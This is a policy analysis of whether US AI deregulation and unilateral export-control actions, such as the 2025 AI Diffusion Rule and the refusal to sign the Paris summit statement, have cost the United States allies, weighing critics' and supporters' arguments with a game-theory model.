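# The claim that AI deregulation and unilateral action cost the United States allies

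## The argument, its terms and the opposing view

The second Trump administration has chosen not to impose binding federal rules on the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). It has also, at times, changed the terms on which other countries can use American AI without asking them first. Some senators, former officials and foreign-policy researchers argue that, as a result, partners trust American products and promises less and are beginning to make arrangements that exclude the United States. The administration and its supporters believe instead that rules would slow American companies, that a technical lead attracts partners, and that refusing to sell to them drives them to China.

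### Three meanings of restraint

"Restraint" in AI policy can mean any of three things, and these can lead to conflicting policies.

A government shows restraint in regulating when it chooses not to impose binding rules on AI companies. It shows restraint in exporting when it withholds chips, software or access to models from other countries, usually through export controls, which are legal limits on sending such things abroad or sharing them with foreign nationals. Restraint in developing means building frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, more slowly than possible.

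Two of these meanings appeared in the debate of September 2026: holding back from developing AI and holding back from regulating it. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reported that several leaders of the American AI industry had called for a coordinated slowdown in development. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked for "responsible pacing" of the technology, according to the Altoona Mirror's *World leaders diverge on AI at UN General Assembly* (2026). President Trump opposed regulation because he did not want development to slow, and answered that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution", as The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026) reported.

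A government that regulates AI lightly at home can still restrict its export heavily. The administration's system for reviewing frontier models before release is voluntary, as Senator Warner's office (2026) noted. Yet in June 2026 it used export controls against two models from the AI company Anthropic, which then "went dark worldwide" for 18 days, as Rasser (2026) wrote in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. In August, five Democratic senators wrote a letter that, according to CyberScoop's summary, faulted the administration for being too passive in some cases and overstepping in others.

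The claim that AI policy loses the United States allies is mainly about restraint in regulating AI, but it also concerns unilateral action, which is a separate issue. A government acts unilaterally when it takes a measure without consulting the partner countries affected. It can regulate, restrict or decline to regulate with or without such consultation. For example, the United States can restrict exports jointly with Japan and the Netherlands or without telling them first, and it can decline to regulate after a year of consultation.

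Allied backlash against US AI policy is not always a response to deregulation. The Biden administration favoured AI safeguards at home, but its January 2025 rule on chip exports still "sparked backlash from allies and partners", according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2025).

### From a refused rule to a lost ally

Critics rarely set out their argument step by step. Put together from its various versions, it runs like this:

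1. A government declines to join common rules on AI, or acts on AI without consulting the countries it affects.
2. Officials and buyers in those countries come to doubt its products, its promises or both.
3. They hedge (keep ties with two rival powers so as not to depend on either), build their own systems, or write rules without it.
4. The government loses markets, influence over technical standards, and help against its rivals.

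The first step of the argument is a matter of public record. The later steps, and the claim that each leads to the next, are empirical. Surveys and official statements give some indication of doubt among allies. Contracts, budgets and memberships are better evidence of hedging because they commit resources. Lost markets and lost influence over standards take years to appear, so they are the hardest part of the argument to check. A useful unit for measuring these effects is the alliance cost, an observable loss of cooperation such as a refused signature, membership in a rival group, a cancelled purchase or withheld information.

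The links between the argument's steps are weaker than the steps themselves. A government can distrust an American supplier and still buy from it if nobody else sells anything as good. It can also build its own models out of industrial ambition, whatever American policy is. Many governments want AI sovereignty, the ability to run and control the AI they rely on without another state's permission, and American AI safety rules would not give them that.

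The argument involves two kinds of doubt. One concerns attraction. Joseph Nye, the American political scientist who coined the term "soft power" in 1990, used it to mean the ability to get others to want what you want through attraction, without payment or force. He traced it to a country's culture, its political values, and foreign policies that others regard as legitimate. If Nye is right, a country gains some soft power when it helps to write common rules and then keeps them, and loses some when it stays out.

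The other concerns credibility, the belief that a state will do what it says and keep supplying what it has promised. A country can have soft power without credibility, or the reverse. For example, one that is much admired may have little credibility because it changes its export rules every few months. Declining to regulate mainly threatens soft power and buyers' confidence that a product is safe, while cutting off a customer without warning threatens credibility. Evidence for one kind of damage is not evidence for the other, and scholars of international relations disagree about how far a broken promise in one field lowers belief in promises elsewhere.

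Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House, applies the argument to products. He told CyberScoop, in *Critics warn America's 'move fast' AI strategy*, that American rules are too weak for American models to win broad adoption in places such as Europe, where standards for commercial AI are often higher. He warned that if Washington does nothing, it may end up following rules that others write, since "not everybody will wait for us". The article's example is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which generated millions of sexualised images of real people without their consent. Regulators in several jurisdictions opened investigations, and several countries threatened to ban or restrict the product. The case fairly illustrates doubt about a product, but a threat to ban one company's chatbot does not show that a country is turning away from American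 AI.

The argument about promises became more prominent after the June 2026 cut-off. That month, Matthew Ferren, a former Defense Department official, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* that the administration needed a strategy to keep allies on board and maintain trust in the American AI stack. The stack is the package of US chips, data centres, models and applications that Washington offers abroad. In their August letter, quoted in Fortune (2026), the senators wrote that without consistent policy, consumers and businesses would have reason to move to foreign vendors, including Chinese ones. They were thinking especially of open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models' trained parameters, and no foreign government can later switch them off.

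Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who led the letter, said that current policy was "pushing the world to Chinese alternatives" and asked for a "transparent, durable, and standardized" regulatory framework, according to her office. But if unpredictability drives customers away, a firm and lasting policy of having no rules would reassure them about supply just as well as a firm set of rules. Legislation may be a more credible way for a government to commit itself, but that is mainly a reason to bind the government rather than to regulate companies.

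### Who makes the argument

Think tanks have produced the most developed versions of the argument. The London-based institute Chatham House argued in *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) that the administration's strategy treats the rest of the world as a market that either the United States or China will supply in full. It compared the likely result to Microsoft Office's hold over business software. The paper listed the EU, India, Canada and Brazil as already trying to reduce their dependence on both American and Chinese technology, but described their efforts as "big commitments and small moves". A commentary in the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* made a similar complaint about tone, saying that when the American plan mentions partners at all, it mostly treats them as potential customers or "obstacles to be brought into compliance".

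The next group is former officials, which includes Daniel, Ferren and Christina Knight, until recently a senior adviser at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing AI models. Knight (2025), in *Why U.S. Leadership in AI Necessitates Global Collaboration*, warned that Vice President Vance's speech at the February 2025 Paris summit may have made allies fear abandonment. She accepts half of the other side's case. She thinks heavy requirements stifle innovation, cites Meta and Apple withholding models from the EU, and wants Washington to keep leaving open-weight models unregulated. But she objects to the United States acting alone, and wants American officials to take part in other countries' rule-making in order to make the rules lighter. Her position is coherent, but the phrase "deregulation costs allies" does not cover it.

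Camille Stewart Gloster, a deputy national cyber director under President Biden, is usually cited alongside others who make this claim, but her comments to CyberScoop were mostly about business. She said that without federal direction, companies have to work out safety practices for themselves and courts will settle liability case by case.

In Congress, those who argue that guardrails would help American AI compete abroad are "mostly Democrats", according to CyberScoop. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona made the diplomatic version of the argument, saying that if the United States creates the rules, "maybe" it can get allies to work within them, and that he hopes this would give it leverage. Nobody has yet tested this idea, because Congress has not written the rules.

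Foreign leaders have called for AI rules, but they have said less about the loss of allies than critics in Washington sometimes suggest. Xinhua reported that at the UN in September 2026, President Lula of Brazil called for regulation of AI and large technology companies, and Guterres proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. Neither said that the United States would lose friends by refusing such rules. Observers such as Gold (2026) drew that inference. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* called the White House and its allies "lonely" in insisting that AI development must accelerate without government ground rules.

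Serving members of the executive branch hardly ever make the argument in public. Doing so would mean criticising their own president, so their silence is weak evidence of what they think. As a result, most people who advance the claim either belong to the opposition or served earlier administrations. Companies that would have to comply with new rules also have an interest in supporting the opposing view. These interests don't show which side is right, but they are a reason to give more weight to what partner governments did than to what Americans say about those governments.

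### The case for light rules and a technical lead

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025, is the fullest official statement of the opposing view. It carries the names of Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. Its three parts cover speeding up innovation, building infrastructure, and leading in "international AI diplomacy and security".

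The plan treats regulation chiefly as an obstacle. It calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" and directs federal agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI development. It also tells them to weigh a US state's AI laws when deciding whether to fund AI projects there, and to review earlier Federal Trade Commission investigations for theories of liability that burden the industry. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican ally of the administration on this subject, gave the reason for this approach when he announced a 2025 hearing, saying that the way to beat China is to out-innovate it, without saddling developers with "European-style regulations".

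Outside government, leaders of the Hoover Institution's Prosperity Program warn in an essay that strict rules would drive talent and investment elsewhere while rivals advanced. Their main historical example is nineteenth-century China, which resisted railways and factories and was soon outmatched. The comparison does not quite fit, because resisting a technology is different from regulating it. They also ask government for clear guidelines on accountability and for testing of AI systems for fairness and reliability. Trump has also acknowledged a need for some regulation, though without specifics, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Hardly anyone argues for never having rules, and the disagreement is over how many there should be, how binding they should be and how soon they should come.

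The opposing argument that bears most directly on allies is that the United States will win them by leading in AI and offering the best product. "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards", according to the White House, whose plan proposes to export the full AI stack to every country "willing to join America's AI alliance". Elly Rostoum, a Google-sponsored fellow writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), summed up the approach as "out-exporting rather than out-regulating China". *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, from the consultancy American Global Strategies, adds that governments and firms abroad will choose on performance, quantity and price as well as trust, and that America must win on all of them.

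This view has considerable merit, and some of the best evidence for it comes from a critic. Chatham House reported in 2025 that the United States held about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance, while the EU's planned "gigafactories", even with France's additional projects, looked set to supply perhaps 2 per cent of global computing power for AI in 2027. It concluded that many countries would face too much pressure to avoid making a deal with the dominant American providers. If so, partners can resent American policy for a long time without acting on that resentment. But buying from American providers for lack of an alternative does not make a country an ally. Chatham House judged that American leadership on these terms would rest on market power, which lasts only as long as the alternatives are worse.

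Supporters of the administration also argue that export limits cause the loss of allies that critics blame on deregulation. According to the plan, failing to meet foreign demand would be "an unforced error, causing these countries to turn to our rivals". American Global Strategies argues that export controls will hurt China less and America more as China develops substitutes for American technology, and that controls on general-purpose AI may no longer be useful.

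CNAS (2025) disputed the factual basis of this in December 2025, arguing that American and allied controls had kept China short of chips. Chinese factories could barely meet demand at home, it argued, so China had few chips left to export, and a country that the United States turned away could not simply buy from China instead. This reply works better for chips than for models. Chinese companies give away capable open-weight models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, which anyone abroad can download despite China's chip shortage.

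The two camps largely agree that cutting customers off does harm. The senators who objected to the June 2026 order and the officials who wrote the 2025 plan both assume that interrupting supply sends buyers to China. They disagree about whether the absence of rules does so as well.

The plan is not fully consistent with its own premise either. Besides offering exports, it says that allies should follow American export controls and should not "backfill", meaning sell to China what American firms may not. If they do not comply, the plan says, Washington should use secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to goods that foreign firms make with American technology. A strategy that relies on attraction would have less need for these measures. Another analysis from the Atlantic Council pointed to a practical conflict, because the same broad export-control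 regime limits how much of the full stack American companies can offer. It also judged governance to be the layer of the stack where the United States is weakest.

### Mutually assured deregulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that states give up safeguards they might otherwise want because they fear that a rival will get ahead by dropping its own. The underlying belief, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", is that every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than removing any risk through oversight. When rivals all act on it, each ends up less safe. The article is about security between competitors and barely covers allies, but it helps explain the first step of the alliance argument, since the same fear reduces international agreements to what Abiri calls toothless statements of principle.

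The table below shows the logic for two countries. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Abiri. Higher numbers are better, and each cell lists country A's result first.

| | B keeps its rules | B drops its rules |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its rules | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A drops its rules | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The numbers follow from a starting value of 3 for each country and two assumptions. First, a country that drops its rules while the other keeps them gains a lead worth 1.5, and the other loses 1.5. Second, each country that drops its rules creates a danger of accidents, cyberattacks or misuse that crosses borders and takes 0.5 from both countries. So if A alone drops its rules, it gets 3 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 4, and B gets 3 − 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. If both drop their rules, neither gains a lead and each loses 0.5 twice, which leaves each with 2.

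A does better by dropping its rules whether B keeps its own (4 against 3) or drops them (2 against 1). The same is true for B, so both drop their rules and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Here *g* is the value of the lead and *r* is the danger that each deregulating country creates. A country gains by dropping its rules, whatever the other side does, exactly when *g* is greater than *r*. If both countries drop their rules, both lose whenever *r* is above zero. The trap therefore exists only when *r* is between zero and *g*, and most of the argument about AI rules can be restated as an argument about *g* and *r*.

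Abiri believes that *g* is small and rejects three assumptions behind the Regulation Sacrifice. First, Abiri argues that leads do not last, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. Second, Abiri argues that rules slow development only slightly, citing companies that credit good governance with streamlining their work and research on environmental regulation, which generally finds small effects on competitiveness. Third, Abiri argues that deregulation does not improve security, because it leaves fewer checks on cyberattacks, biological weapons and eventually uncontrollable AI. The second claim is the weakest, because findings about factory emissions may not apply to AI models. Test scores support the first claim well, but a lead of a few months could still be valuable if foreign customers commit to a supplier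 during that time and then stay.

If Abiri is right, the dilemma disappears. With *g* at 0.3 and *r* still at 0.5, a country that drops its rules alone gets 2.8, less than the 3 it would have had by keeping them. If its rival drops its rules, the country still does better by keeping its own (2.2 against 2). Governments that deregulate would then be making a mistake, and they would need better information more than a treaty. Abiri argues that the mistake persists because it suits companies that dislike oversight and politicians who like a simple story.

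The officials who favour light rules can be read as believing that *g* is large and *r* is close to zero. If that is right, mutual deregulation does almost no harm, which also removes the trap.

The table's conclusion also fails when the game repeats. Suppose each country keeps its rules as long as the other does, and abandons them for good once the other defects. A country that defects gains 1 point now and loses 1 point in every later round. Cooperation holds if each side values the next round at least half as much as the present one and can see what the other is doing. The second condition is hard to meet because, as Abiri concedes, Beijing's internal deliberations are opaque.

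China's conduct only partly fits the story of a mutual race. Abiri shows that Chinese leaders described AI as a contest among powers, and that regulators softened their 2023 rules on generative AI by removing a blanket licensing requirement. The rules were still binding and required security assessments, algorithm filings and adherence to "core socialist values". Three years later, Gold contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with Xi Jinping's position.

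The table has only two players, and its largest omission for this report is the third countries that the alliance argument is about. Suppose a country that drops its rules also loses an amount *p* because partners pull back. Dropping the rules then benefits the country only if *g* is greater than *r* + *p*. Critics of the administration claim that *p* is positive and large. Its supporters think *p* is about zero, or even negative, because the lead attracts more partners than the missing rules repel. Nobody has measured *p*, and it probably depends on the alternatives, because a partner that wants well-regulated AI has less reason to leave one supplier when the rival has dropped its rules too.

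### Five questions to ask of each case

Most of the evidence on *p* comes from particular disputes, and in most of them several things happened at once. Five questions help to tell those things apart.

1. Did Washington decline to make rules, restrict what others could have, or act alone? It may have done more than one, but only the first is evidence about deregulation.

2. Were the objectors treaty allies? An ally has a defence treaty with the United States, as Canada and Japan do. A partner, such as India, cooperates without one. China's objections show no alliance cost, and a partner that was already hedging in 2020 shows less of one than a NATO member that starts to hedge in 2026.

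3. What did they do, as opposed to say? Speeches are cheap, and a leader may have domestic reasons to scold Washington while signing a contract with an American cloud company the same week.

4. What else could explain it? Tariffs, Trump's demands for Greenland and arguments over Ukraine have all strained the same relationships in the same months. Tariffs can also do their damage inside AI policy: in CSIS's *Unpacking the Trump Administration's Plan to Win the AI Race*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies put tariff volatility first among five problems in carrying out the Action Plan, because it disrupts access to components such as semiconductors. A European government that buys fewer American AI services in 2026 could be reacting to any of these.

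5. What would the opposite policy have cost? Binding rules might have delayed American products or kept some of them off the market, as Knight says European rules did with models from Meta and Apple. Free export of chips would have pleased buyers and, if CNAS is right about the shortage, might have given up a real constraint on China. An alliance cost counts against a policy only to the extent that the alternative would have come cheaper.

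## The 2025 chip export rule that sorted allies into tiers

The first case is the chip export rule that the Biden administration issued a week before leaving office. It runs against the simple form of the claim because allies objected to a regulation. The case is evidence about export limits and unilateral action, but it has almost no bearing on whether light domestic rules for AI companies put partners off.

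### How the tiers and caps worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The bureau wanted companies to store the weights (trained parameters) of the most advanced American models abroad only under strict security. It also wanted the very large chip clusters that train such models to be located where there was little risk of misuse or diversion. Diversion here mostly means chips reaching China through a third country.

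The bureau's method was to require a licence for sending advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, and then to ease that requirement for some buyers. The result was three tiers, as the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework* explained:

- The top tier had 18 foreign members: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten EU countries (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden). Companies based there could buy the best chips without a licence once they had certified that they would not pass them on to companies based elsewhere.
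- The bottom tier held Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Strict controls on them already existed and did not change.
- The middle tier was everyone else, from Poland and Israel to India and Brazil.

The bureau set limits for the middle tier in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the usual standard of comparison for AI chips at the time, has a TPP of about 15,800. The table uses that figure to convert the limits into H100 equivalents.

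| Route for a middle-tier buyer | Limit in TPP | Roughly, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Licensed exports, per country, 2025 to 2027 in total | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, if the government gave security assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| A vetted data-centre company, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
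| A vetted data-centre company, per country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

The rule's best-known figure was its country cap of 50,000 chips. *Poland challenges U.S. chip export restrictions as consultations continue* (Polskie Radio, 2025), for instance, described it as Poland's import limit. Poland could have imported more, because a data-centre company that passed the bureau's security vetting had its own allowance outside the cap. By 2027 one such company could have held six times as many chips in Poland as the cap allowed for all unvetted buyers together. Large American cloud companies with a global authorisation could also put up to 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country, and 25 per cent in the tier as a whole, as long as at least half stayed in the United States.

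The bureau did intend to keep these countries behind the frontier of AI. It set the allowances for vetted companies to stay about 12 months behind the computing clusters it expected the most advanced models to need.

The controls on model weights covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Exporters needed a licence for every destination, with an exception for companies from top-tier countries that met security conditions. Applications to send weights to middle-tier countries faced a presumption of denial. The bureau exempted open-weight models, none of which was known to have reached the threshold, and put no new limits on using models remotely, so a Polish firm could still build its products on an American model. But it also claimed jurisdiction over weights that foreigners trained abroad on chips made with American technology, which would have brought a closed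 Polish model above the threshold under American export law.

### The allies in the middle tier

Seventeen of the EU's 27 members were in the middle tier, including every country that has joined since 2004, along with Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal (Wójtowicz and Zaręba, *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, Polish Institute of International Affairs, 2025). Nineteen of NATO's 32 members were also in the middle tier, while neutral Ireland was in the top tier.

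The European Commission objected the same day. Its *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". The Baltic governments objected that the rule put EU members in different tiers. The Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania* said the rule risked "creating artificial divisions in the EU Single Market" and undermining the three countries' AI industries. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) said Washington was treating NATO allies unequally.

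Polish officials objected more bluntly. Krzysztof Gawkowski, the deputy prime minister responsible for digital affairs, said Washington had not informed Poland of the decision, and his ministry said nobody had consulted it. He took this as a sign that the US administration "does not understand that it has a loyal ally", according to PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions*. Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries with restricted AI* (2025) reported that Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw, understood the document to mean that middle-tier countries "should forget about developing their own superintelligence". The 12-month lag in the allowances largely supports his reading.

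Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) described a practical worry, that the limits could derail plans to train models on European supercomputers. But few buyers faced going without chips. PISM expected no noticeable effect on Poland in the short term. In *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace judged that the cap was high enough to cover much commercial use in most countries, with India the main exception. For most of the Europeans, the ranking seems to have hurt more than the cap. A month before the rule came out, an industry source had told the Carnegie Endowment that country caps could become a "trustometer", an explicit measure of how much Washington trusted each state.

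Much of this offence was avoidable. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy supported a tiered system but thought Poland, Portugal and the rest of the EU posed little risk of smuggling and belonged in the favoured group. They also faulted the rule for never mentioning that a country could move up a tier. Dariusz Standerski, a Polish deputy digital minister, said the outgoing administration could not give a specific reason for Poland's placement, according to a news story on Froggyweb.

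### Whether limits send buyers to China

The bureau began its defence of a worldwide licence with smuggling. Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips, and anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them and send them anywhere at once. Controls on a few countries tend to push smuggling elsewhere. After Washington restricted sales to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia, as Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy pointed out. This is a good reason to watch sales everywhere, but it doesn't explain why the rule put Poland in a lower tier than Germany.

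The other argument in the rule's defence, for keeping the largest clusters in trusted countries, is part of a wider disagreement. The Carnegie Endowment described that disagreement in December 2024, after dozens of interviews with companies, officials and researchers, and called the two camps "control" and "diffusion".

Supporters of strict controls want to keep frontier chips and model weights within a small group of allies. Many expect AI to transform the balance of power within years, so they think even a short lead would matter a great deal. They worry that a host government could seize a data centre on its soil or steal the weights stored there. Some also argue that a race among four or five AI powers would leave each less time for safety testing than a race between two.

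People in the diffusion camp tend to think that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did. They therefore care most about how widely a country uses the technology and whose products the rest of the world builds on, and they think export limits lose customers. They cite commercial satellites, where American controls may have helped rival industries grow. They also expect diplomatic harm, since countries such as India and the UAE could lose interest in cooperating on AI safety if Washington cut their access to chips. People between the camps would trade chips for concessions, country by country. The Diffusion Rule was a compromise among these positions.

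The dispute depends mainly on how soon powerful AI arrives, which export data can't settle. The claim about Chinese suppliers is easier to check. Polish industry experts made it within two weeks of the rule's release, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish AI ambitions threatened by U.S. chip export limits* (2025). Diffusion advocates already had an example in Saudi Arabia, which expanded its joint ventures with Alibaba and SenseTime and invested $400 million in the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI when it faced earlier American restrictions.

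Those deals predate the Diffusion Rule, so it can't have caused them. They are also weak evidence about the earlier controls, because a rich state may want a share of Chinese AI companies whatever Washington sells it, and a stake in Zhipu is no substitute for Nvidia chips. The UAE, under similar restrictions, moved away from China. Its leading technology company, G42, reportedly divested from Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment as part of a partnership with Microsoft that depended on American chips. Washington was then slow to grant the export licences, and Emirati sources told the Carnegie Endowment that the Chinese government cited the delay as proof of American arrogance and unreliability. The UAE's experience suggests that withholding chips can pull a buyer away from China, but only if the United States eventually supplies them.

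The stronger objection to the claim is the shortage of Chinese chips, which CNAS described and the Carnegie Endowment had noted a year earlier. Diffusion advocates answer that running a trained model may take fewer cutting-edge chips than training one, so China could offer foreign governments data centres in their own countries while American companies offered only a remote service. This forecast is about the later 2020s, so it could be right even if nobody had switched by 2025.

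### What four months could show

The Commerce Department issued the rule on 13 January 2025. On 13 May, two days before exporters had to comply, it announced that it would not enforce the rule. No cap took effect, so no buyer had to find another supplier because of one.

Poland and the European Commission both responded by trying to get further into the American system. Poland's response, which is the best documented, was to lobby. Gawkowski asked the foreign minister and the Commission to intervene, and in February he raised the matter with Vice President Vance at the Paris AI summit. In March, Standerski called the talks with the new administration "very constructive" and saw "a big chance" of reaching the top tier. The Commission had said in January that it looked forward to dealing with the next administration.

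A company in another middle-tier country may have ordered from Huawei in those months, but even a complete record showing no such order would prove little. Governments and companies plan data centres over years, the caps would have taken time to limit purchases, China had few chips to spare, and everyone could see that a new president might scrap the rule. Both camps would therefore have predicted no change of supplier by May. Four months was long enough for a first reaction, and Poland's was to complain and negotiate. A complaint is a sign of damage, but a much weaker one than a cancelled purchase.

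Losing the help of countries that Washington needs against China could have done more serious harm. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned that Japan and the Netherlands might stop cooperating on controls over chip-making equipment if the United States restricted its closest allies as well. The rule placed both countries in the top tier, so it did not test this warning.

### Repeal and what has replaced the rule

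In repealing the rule, the Commerce Department said it would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with requirements and undermined diplomatic relations, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The last reason is the alliance argument used against regulation instead of deregulation, and the reactions in Europe give it some support. But Microsoft and other companies had also pressed for looser limits, so it is hard to say how much the allies' complaints influenced the repeal.

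At first, the department announced the repeal only in a press release. On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided that the department's refusal to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which it should have sent to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that the government has five years to pursue violations. For a year and a half, the rule stayed on the books while buyers and sellers had only a promise that it would not be applied and no general replacement.

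Non-enforcement also opened a gap in the controls on chips for China, which the department closed with guidance on 31 May 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that an anonymous source in the chip supply chain had told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips passed through the gap. The estimate rests on that source alone, and an Nvidia official said the department had already told the company by letter that it needed licences. If the estimate is even roughly right, the leak was several times larger than the cap that upset Poland, and is a drawback to weigh against the diplomatic gains of repeal.

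A series of piecemeal measures followed. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) changed how licences for China and Macau are reviewed, with a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies in third countries. By July, American regulations included a list of approved chip buyers in the UAE, which CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* reproduces. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) described a tiered review of chip exports developing alongside the American AI Exports Program, which promotes sales of the full AI stack. When reports of new tiers spread in March, the Commerce Department denied that it was bringing back the Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", according to 3DTested's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.

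The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded most of the rule, including the controls on model weights, on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) describes new limits introduced in the same document. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. They also need a licence to send them anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will give Chinese-headquartered companies remote use of more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 760 H100s. The bureau says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

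The new limits took effect on the day they were published, and the public could not formally comment until then. The 2025 rule had given exporters four months to comply.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had predicted something like this in May 2025. They expected new controls in Southeast Asia to push smugglers towards India, other parts of Asia or Latin America, and they expected officials eventually to tire of chasing them and return to tiers. Brazil's place on the list fits the prediction, although the bureau cited a risk of diversion there rather than showing that smugglers had arrived. Washington is again sorting countries by how far it trusts them with chips. The five newly restricted countries include Thailand, a treaty ally, but not Poland or the Baltic states.

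## The Paris and New Delhi summits

A series of international AI summits is a better test of whether the United States loses allies by declining to make rules than the dispute over chips, which was about what it would sell. Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and others followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Each ended with a declaration that was not legally binding. The United States signed the first two, refused to sign in Paris in February 2025, and signed again in New Delhi a year later.

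### The Paris statement and the two refusals

The French hosts' text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Digital Watch, 2025), set out six broad priorities, such as narrowing digital divides and avoiding market concentration, but few practical measures. According to the statement, nine countries founded a platform for public-interest AI projects. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, backed a network of observatories on jobs, and reaffirmed their support for a UN dialogue and scientific panel on AI. They made no new promises about testing or restricting advanced models.

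The copy of the Paris summit statement on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. Other counts are slightly higher, possibly because some signed late. China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and 25 of America's 31 NATO allies signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

Washington gave no immediate reason, as Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters, so most accounts of its motives are second-hand. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reported that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* listed their objections as the environment, a role for the UN and references to existential risk from AI. The last objection is doubtful, because neither the final statement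 nor the draft of 30 January that Transformer's *Leaked* published mentions existential risk.

Baroness Twycross (2025), a minister, explained Britain's decision not to sign the communique in a letter to another member of the House of Lords. She wrote that the government agreed with much of the text but found too little practical clarity on global governance and not enough on the harder questions about national security. Britain had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. A Downing Street spokesman insisted that the decision "isn't about the US", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*.

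Not everyone found this convincing. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, had told Transformer that if the Americans stayed out, Britain should strongly consider doing the same. So the idea of following Washington had been raised, though ministers may not have acted on it.

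### Vance's argument

Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He made four points:

- The administration would keep American AI the "gold standard" and make the United States the partner of choice.
- Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
- AI must remain free of ideological bias and censorship.
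- AI should make workers more productive and not replace them.

His case against regulation was partly about competition. He argued that compliance costs are a heavy burden on small firms, and that the people who call most loudly for strict rules often already lead the market. In his view, when a large company asks for safety regulation, governments should therefore ask whether it would benefit the public or the company.

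Vance asked European governments to approach AI with optimism and to support international rules that foster the technology instead of stifling it. He said the United States "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on American technology companies, and he described the EU's laws on online content and data protection as burdens. He complained that friendly countries were deindustrialising and pushing reliable power off their grids. He also warned against buying cheap, subsidised technology from authoritarian states, which he said would bind buyers to "an authoritarian master".

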